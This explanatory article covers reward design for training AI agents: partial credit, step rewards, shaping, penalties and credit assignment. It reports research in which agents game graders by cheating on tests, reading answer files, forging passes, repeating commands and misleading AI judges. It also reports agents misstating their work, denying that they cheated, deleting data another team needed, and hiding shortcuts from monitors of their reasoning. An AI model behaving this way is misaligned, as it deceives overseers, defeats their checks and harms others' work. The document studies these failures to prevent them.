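If a checkpoint is worth w and the agent passes it with probability p, it contributes w²p(1 − p) to the variance of the scores. A routine checkpoint worth 0.1 that the agent passes half the time contributes 0.0025, about the same as a final result worth 0.5 that it achieves once in a hundred runs. Early in training, the two therefore have about the same influence on which runs score well, even though the designer made the final result worth five times as much. An agent may also gain more by collecting easy points than by attempting the hard part, much as models pad factual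 answers with trivial claims.

Partial credit is most misleading when the last step is the purpose of the task. Suppose an agent has to correct an invoice and send it to a customer. Of four runs, one fails early, two prepare a fully correct invoice but never send it, and one sends it.

| Run | Partial score | Advantage | Advantage with completion bonus | Advantage if all-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
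| Fails early | 0.2 | −1.7 | −1.2 | −0.6 |
| Doesn't send | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Doesn't send | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Sends | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

With plain partial credit, training makes the agent more likely to leave the invoice unsent. TheAgentCompany's formula, used in the fourth column, mildly discourages runs that do this but still scores them above the early failure. The bonus for finishing helps only if at least one run in the group finishes. If none does, the runs that leave the invoice unsent score highest, and training favours them under either formula.

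AI graders can also wrongly give credit to unfinished responses. When Yu and colleagues tested their reward model on responses that contained reasoning but no final answer, it gave credit 11.5% of the time. The correct answer often appeared in the reasoning, but the response never stated it as the final answer.

It is therefore worth measuring separately how often an agent gets close to success and how often it finishes from there. Liu and Qian (2026), in *Reach or Solve?*, did this for simulated household tasks by finding moments when an agent was exactly two actions from success, then restoring those moments for different agents to continue from. The success rate is the product of the two rates, so an agent that gets close in 60% of runs and finishes 10% of those succeeds 6% of the time. Reinforcement learning improved both skills in their tests, and the agent trained with it reached the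 two-action point about six times as often as one trained only by imitation. A partial score that rises during training doesn't show whether both skills are improving.

### Passes that the agent didn't earn

An outcome reward also gives an honest pass and a cheated one the same score. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) trace this problem to compressing everything the developer wants into a single number, so that very different runs can get the same score.

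In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks. They passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved the task honestly only 26.1% of the time. Models cheated in 37.1% of all passes, either by searching the internet for published solutions or by reading the answer from the test's own files. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this use of information that the agent wasn't meant to have "solution contamination". A developer who rewarded every pass would also have reinforced this cheating.

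The partial-credit formula affects which kinds of cheating increase the reward. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that deleted a failing test it hadn't managed to convert, then reported that the conversion was complete. Suppose a project has 17 tests and the agent passes 16. If the reward is the share of tests passed, deleting the failing test raises it from 0.94 to 1. T1's count of passed tests would stay at 16, so the agent would gain nothing. But counting doesn't protect against an agent that forges a pass, and T1's tests run on a machine the agent controls, with nothing to detect tampering.

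Newer models differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives the figures for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

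| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's broad definition covers tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using. Gray Swan's rates aren't comparable with those of Kouremetis, who used different tasks and counted a narrower set of behaviours.

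Even a low rate of cheating can matter in training, because the algorithm reinforces whatever scores best. If an agent cheats in 0.8% of runs, a group of 16 runs has a 12% chance of containing at least one that cheats. If it cheats in 4.1% of runs, the chance is 49%. The 0.8% and 4.1% rates come from finished models on Gray Swan's scenarios, and a model in training could cheat more or less often.

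Telling agents not to cheat can reduce cheating but doesn't reliably prevent it. Kouremetis's strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviours and warned of automatic failure, reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. For four models, an instruction against cheating increased it. Asking agents afterwards whether they cheated is also unreliable. The UK AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most would not admit it when asked.

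A developer can have another model look for cheating and subtract a penalty from the reward, but the agent may learn to evade that model as well. When Wong and colleagues tried this, most of their training runs still ended in reward hacking. Some answers that replaced the tests included an explanation after the code, which made the AI judge slightly more likely to miss the cheating. Such explanations appeared in 5% of the cheating answers without a judge and in 29% with one. A simulated monitor with 90% accuracy and random errors worked better than real monitors of similar accuracy, because its mistakes had no pattern for the agent to learn.

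## Rewarding the single steps of an agent's run

An outcome reward doesn't show which of an agent's steps were good. In group-relative training, every step gets the same advantage as the whole run. If the sales report scores better than the other attempts in its group, training makes the agent more likely both to check the staffing correctly and to delete the raw data. If the report scores worse, both become less likely. Dividing the credit for a result among the decisions that led to it is called the credit assignment problem. Developers often try to solve it with step rewards, which are training signals for individual steps.

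The simplest step reward is +1 for a valid step and −1 for an invalid one. If each step is judged at face value, the sales run has seven valid steps and three invalid ones, for a total of +4. If steps that inherit an error also count as invalid, the total is −4. The second agent, whose four small mistakes affected nothing else, gets +2 under both rules. If training compares only these two runs, it encourages the one that destroyed the data under the face-value rule and discourages it when inherited errors count.

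The choice of rule also changes how much credit each step of the run gets. A step can only affect what comes after it, so the usual method credits each step with the sum of the rewards from that step to the end.

| Step | Reward at face value | Credit | Reward with inherited errors | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Loads the data | +1 | 4 | +1 | −4 |
| 2. Cleans the data | +1 | 3 | +1 | −5 |
| 3. Uses the wrong exchange rates | −1 | 2 | −1 | −6 |
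| 4. Computes totals | +1 | 3 | −1 | −5 |
| 5. Computes growth rates | +1 | 2 | −1 | −4 |
| 6. Draws charts | +1 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| 7. Checks staffing | +1 | 0 | +1 | −2 |
| 8. Deletes the raw data | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| 9. Makes a recommendation | +1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 10. Leaves a typo | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If steps are graded at face value, using the wrong exchange rates earns a credit of +2, because most of the later steps look fine. Counting inherited errors gives that step the lowest credit in the run, as it should, but it also ranks loading the data correctly (−4) below deleting it (−3). Training algorithms usually subtract a baseline, such as the average credit in other runs, so a step's credit alone doesn't determine whether training makes it more likely.

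### Sum, average or minimum

Adding up the rewards also pays an agent for taking more steps. Here are three ways to combine the face-value rewards of a whole run:

| Run | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sales run | 4 | 0.4 | −1 |
| The sales run with ten harmless extra steps | 14 | 0.7 | −1 |
| A perfect run of ten steps | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| A run that stops after two valid steps | 2 | 1 | 1 |

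With the sum, reopening the same file ten times raises the faulty run's score above the perfect one's. Padding can raise the average only to a limited extent, and it can't raise the minimum at all. But both methods give full marks to an agent that loads the data, cleans it and quits, so they need to be combined with an outcome reward. The minimum is also the same for a run with one mistake as for a run with seven, unless the grader gives finer scores than +1 and −1.

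*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) compared the sum and the minimum in training models to solve math problems, using a step grader trained on the human labels in PRM800K. In one wrong solution from training, the first three steps only discussed how to approach the problem and the other six tried to solve it. With the sum, the three discussion steps got credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82 and all six solution steps got negative credits, so the model was learning to discuss problems without solving them.

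Their alternative gives every step up to and including the worst one the worst step's score, and gives later steps nothing. In practice, they use a smoother version that puts most of the weight on low scores. In the same solution, this lowered the probability of all nine steps, and lowered that of the first incorrect step the most. Training with the sum collapsed almost at once, whereas training with the minimum performed as well as training on checked final answers after 30% as many updates. Adding checked answers for a tenth of the problems improved the best model further.

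Using the minimum has drawbacks too. If the grader considers the exchange rates the worst step of the sales run, loading and cleaning the data get the same bad score, and deleting the data gets none. *CAPO* (2025) suppresses only the erroneous steps, so that the correct parts of a failed attempt aren't penalized. Cheng and colleagues also saw models' answers shrink to a single step or to none, and changed the baseline to prevent the single-step answers. Even solutions that the answer checker had accepted could wreck a training run within five updates if they were long and repetitive.

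### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

Step rewards caused problems long before language models. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for moving towards a goal. It learned to ride in circles and collect the reward on every lap, because there was no penalty for riding away from the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards avoid this. The designer chooses a potential Φ, which gives a number to every state the agent can be in, such as how many sections of a report are correct. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

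F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 by which training reduces the value of a reward for each step of delay. For a run that passes through the states s₀, s₁ and so on up to s_T, the discounted extra rewards add up to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

because everything in between cancels. If the potential is 0 once the run has ended, only −Φ(s₀) is left. Every run from the same starting point gets that same amount, whatever the agent does, so the extra rewards can't change which policy (rule for choosing actions) is best.

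With γ = 1, suppose an agent completes three sections of a report, spoils one and repairs it. Its extra rewards are +1, +1, +1, −1 and +1, then −3 when it hands in the report and the potential drops to 0, for a total of 0. Spoiling and repairing a section a hundred times would also earn nothing. If the designer leaves out the final −3, the agent keeps three points for its sections, even if it never sends the report to anyone. The extra reward then becomes partial credit, with the weaknesses described in the previous section.

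Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged unless the designer knows more about the particular task.

The potential can be any function of the state, so even a poor judge of progress could supply it without changing which policy is best. But the theorem covers only the best policy, not the one an agent will have learned after 50 updates. The extra rewards also don't help if the trainer adds them up and compares only the totals of whole runs, because they cancel in the sum. And many current methods rescale step scores by comparing runs, after which the scores generally no longer fit the formula.

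### When step rewards keep an agent from finishing

*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (Zhao, Cao and Hu, 2026) shows what step rewards can do without such protection, using an agent that edits film trailers. The researchers built 797 tasks from 49 films and their released trailers. The agent had to choose shots, put them in order, trim them into a rough cut, or make a fine cut by adding sound and transitions. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, for 50 updates on 716 tasks, then tested it four times on each of the other 81, which came from films it hadn't seen.

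One version learned from the outcome reward alone. In two others, an AI judge also scored every turn, and the advantage of a turn was

A = A(outcome) + λ × A(turn).

The second term compares the turn's score with the scores for the same-numbered turn in other attempts at the task. One version kept the weight λ at 0.5 throughout. The other kept it at 0.5 for 20 updates, reduced it to zero over the next ten, and then used only the outcome reward.

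In this table, the shorter tasks are the three types other than fine cuts, and their scores are averages over those types.

| Training | Shorter tasks | Fine cuts | All tasks | Tool calls per run | Runs cut off unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 61 | 1.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 52 | 0.3% |
| Fixed step-reward weight | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 166 | 44.1% |
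| Weight reduced to zero | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 100 | 6.2% |

With the fixed weight, the agent kept calling tools to gather evidence and often used up its budget before delivering anything. Late in training, its step rewards were still rising while its outcome rewards fell. The turn scores are relative and average out to zero at each turn, so this differs somewhat from the padding problem of the plain sum. But an agent can still gain by making each turn look more diligent than the same turn in other attempts. Zhao and colleagues suggest that looking at more footage and reasoning for longer helped at first, but that the agent later overdid both.

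Reducing the weight to zero undid most of the harm and kept some of the benefit. The agent still looked at far more footage than the agent trained on outcomes alone. Nearly all its advantage over that agent came from fine cuts, where even the fixed weight helped.

One possible reason is that fine cuts mix good and bad turns. In the untrained model's fine cuts, the judge rated 17% of turns positive and 36% negative. On the shorter tasks, it rated 43% to 55% positive and 9% to 12% negative. An outcome reward treats all turns in a run alike, so it loses more information when the run is mixed. But fine cuts also take the most turns, which is another possible reason, and four types of task are too few to tell the two explanations apart.

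The gain on fine cuts calls for some caution. Fine cuts are the only type that AI judges mark entirely, and the same judge supplied the outcome reward in training and marked the final test. That test included only 26 fine cuts. Zhao and colleagues also chose when to reduce the weight after seeing the fixed-weight version go wrong, and a developer starting on a new task wouldn't have that information.

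More detailed feedback alone didn't help either. In another version, the agent learned to imitate, word by word, a copy of itself that had extra information. When the copy was given the reference answers, the overall score hardly changed. When it was given an AI model's suggestions for each turn, the score fell to 0.04 and runs shrank to 12 turns.

### Penalizing bad steps

Penalties avoid some of this trouble, because an agent can't use them to raise its score by doing more. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) argue that penalties are also easier to get right. A program can often tell that an agent has deleted a database or called a customer outside business hours, but judging whether a step brings the task closer to completion can be as hard as doing the task.

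They explain when a step signal can help group-relative training at all. If a run's reward is its outcome O plus β times a step signal P, the variance of the rewards within a group is

Var(O) + β²Var(P) + 2β Cov(O, P).

When every attempt in the group fails, O is the same for all of them, so only β²Var(P) is left. The agent can then learn only if P differs between attempts. Penalties usually make P differ, because some attempts break a rule and others don't. Bonuses for progress do so only if some attempts make progress, which is rare on hard tasks.

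Li and Shi kept the outcome reward and added a penalty for each action that broke a rule. On TerminalBench, a small model trained this way committed 0.66 violations per run, compared with 3.71 for the same model trained on outcomes alone. It also took about three times as many productive actions, so it didn't reduce violations by doing less. The success rates were 9.7% and 12.2%, a difference within the normal variation between training runs. But with so few successes, this test couldn't reveal much of a drop in performance. Simpler system-administration and customer-service tasks provide better evidence about performance, because success stayed high while violations nearly disappeared.

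When the penalty was used without an outcome reward, the success rate dropped to zero in every training run, because an agent that does nothing breaks no rules. Li and Shi's full method also gives credit for following a rule, starts with a few demonstrations of correct behaviour, and phases out the step signals once the agent complies. Without the extra credit and the demonstrations, results varied between training runs.

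In the sales run, a rule against deleting a file that has no backup would catch step 8, but no simple rule would catch the wrong exchange rates. Penalties of this kind therefore can't replace a grader that understands the work.

Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, use penalties for a different purpose, which is to protect another step reward from hacking. Their agent plans its work in stages, and a mixture of programs and AI judges decides whether each stage has met its goal. With the outcome reward at +1 or −1, the steps of a stage get these rewards:

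| | Stage met its goal | Stage missed its goal |
|---|---|---|
| Run succeeded | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Run failed | −0.8 | −1.2 |

A good stage in a failed run therefore always scores lower than a bad stage in a successful run. The stage rewards apply only to groups of attempts in which either none succeed or at least three quarters do, because the agent learns less from outcomes alone in those groups.

Agents can still fool the judges. If a stage requires repeated attempts at a fix, an agent can run the same test command several times to look as if it had tried. Wang and colleagues therefore use programs to look for repeated or empty commands. Any step with such a command gets −1 or less, but avoiding them earns no bonus.

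They tested the penalty by training a model with 9 billion parameters for 30 updates with and without it. The full method, which includes the penalty, raised the share of software problems solved on SWE-bench Verified from 44.0% to 56.0%, and the agent hardly repeated commands at all. Without the penalty, the share reached only 49.4%, and the agent repeated commands 67% more often than before training. But the programs only recognize tricks that somebody has thought of, so an agent could still learn a new one.

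### Making step credit depend on the whole run

Another way to stop an agent from collecting step rewards for their own sake is to give them only when the result is right. *OPENREWARD* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) does this with a judge model, which searches for evidence and then picks the better of two long answers. A correct choice earns 1 point, plus up to 0.5 for using suitable search tools. A wrong choice earns nothing, however well the model searched.

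When Hu and colleagues rewarded tool use regardless of the final choice, the model searched far too much. It hardly searched when they rewarded only the final choice, and its accuracy dropped. Rewarding correct choices and adding a bonus for tool use only when the choice was correct avoided both problems. Doubling the bonus made no significant difference.

However, the step reward disappears in groups where every attempt fails, and the outcome reward gives no signal there either. In such a group, an agent that got the sales recommendation wrong would receive nothing for its correct staffing check. The model in this experiment chose between only two answers, so it could easily be right some of the time, but agents with long tasks may fail on every attempt.

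*DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal et al., 2026) instead fixes the total credit for a run and only moves it between steps. The method needs no check of the final result. For each task, an AI judge reads the instructions and six attempts, writes criteria, and drops any criterion that all six meet. The judge then scores each attempt and names the steps that made the attempt pass or fail each criterion.

Suppose p of the criteria that cite a step passed and f failed. The quality of the step is

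Q = p / (p + f).

A step that no criterion cites gets the average quality of the cited steps. Each step then receives credit in proportion to its quality Q if the run as a whole did better than its group, or blame in proportion to 1 − Q if the run did worse.

Suppose the sales run has an advantage of −1 and its steps are equally long. One failed criterion cites the exchange rates, another cites the deletion, and a passed criterion cites the staffing check.

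| Step | Q | Blame share (1 − Q) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | 0 | 1 | −1.5 |
| Deletion | 0 | 1 | −1.5 |
| Staffing check | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Each of the other seven | 1/3 | 2/3 | −1 |

The advantages still add up to −10, as they would if every step got −1. Extra steps can't give the run more total weight than it would have in ordinary group-relative training, and a long step gets no more credit than a short one of the same quality. But training discourages the seven steps that no criterion mentions as much as before, including those that correctly load and clean the data.

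Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps such as shopping and messaging apps. Programs check whether the agent has completed a task, but only the version in the second row of this table could learn from those checks.

| Training | Tasks completed | Tasks completed, harder set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4% | 49.7% |
| Outcome reward | 80.0% | 59.9% |
| Fixed criteria | 81.1% | 60.5% |
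| Fixed criteria and step credit | 81.9% | 59.4% |
| Changing criteria | 82.1% | 59.3% |
| Changing criteria and step credit | 85.3% | 61.5% |

The full method gained 15.9 points over the untrained model and 5.3 over the outcome reward. Programs graded the final test, so the gain can't come from pleasing an AI judge. But most of the gain doesn't depend on step credit. On the harder set, the full method scored only one point higher than plain fixed criteria. Gandhi and colleagues repeated the tests but not the training, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

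Changing the criteria kept the reward informative. With fixed criteria, the agent met about 95% of them within 25 updates, and after that most attempts scored alike. Pass rates on the changing criteria averaged 67% to 74%, because the judge kept looking for things that at least one attempt had got wrong. But a rising or falling score no longer shows whether the agent is improving, since the criteria also change.

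Gandhi and colleagues concede that better results don't prove that a method credited the right steps. It could credit the wrong steps and still improve the agent.

### Restarting from the error

A trainer can also find out which steps mattered by restarting the run from an earlier point. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, turn the restarts described earlier into a training method. The model writes four new endings from the point before its first error. The trainer then compares these endings and changes only how the model writes them. All four share the same beginning, so any difference in their results comes from what the model did after that point.

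The model is rewarded here only for the outcome of each ending, not for individual steps. Finding the error only determines where the new endings begin.

The choice of restart point matters. On programming problems, the method reached the same success rate two to three times as fast as ordinary group-relative training, while restarting at random points was no faster. It also did best among the trained versions on most of ten sets of reasoning questions. Samanta and colleagues offer a theoretical reason. In their analysis, if only a share p of the points in an attempt leave room for improvement, random restarts need a number of samples that grows with 1/p². If p is 10%, restarting only from the useful points would need about a hundredth as many.

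In practice, the model placed the error later than Claude Opus 4.5, the reference, in about half of the cases, so the new endings started from text that already contained an error. From those points, at least one of the four endings succeeded 16.3% of the time, compared with 28.7% from error-free points. A better step grader should therefore speed up training, even though it never assigns a reward.

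Samanta and colleagues tested the method on written reasoning and code, where going back only means deleting text. To go back in an agent's run, the trainer would have to restore every file and database to its earlier state. That is possible in a simulation, but not after an agent has sent a real email or deleted the only copy of something.

### Pleasing the judge and hiding the reasoning

Most of these methods rely on an AI judge, and a model can learn to get higher scores from the judge without doing better work. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with judges that scored whole answers, in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They chose one AI model as the standard, trained smaller judges to imitate it, and used those judges' scores to train other models.

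When the small judge gave a score without reasoning first, the hacking was easy to spot because the trained model's scores from the small judge kept rising while its scores from the standard began to fall. When the small judge reasoned before scoring, both scores rose, which looked like success. But when Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the models had learned to write answers that misled the judges. The same answers did well on a public benchmark that uses a different AI model as its judge. Checking a trained model with a second AI judge may therefore not be enough, and someone has to read a sample of the outputs.

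Step rewards could also make an agent's reasoning less informative. A grader that scores every step of a run may score the agent's thoughts too. If it penalizes a thought that considers a shortcut, the agent can avoid the penalty equally well by giving up the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it.

Anyone who uses an agent's thoughts to find its mistakes therefore has a reason not to reward or penalize those thoughts. In the sales run, a developer could penalize the agent for deleting the data but not for the thought in which it decided to do so.
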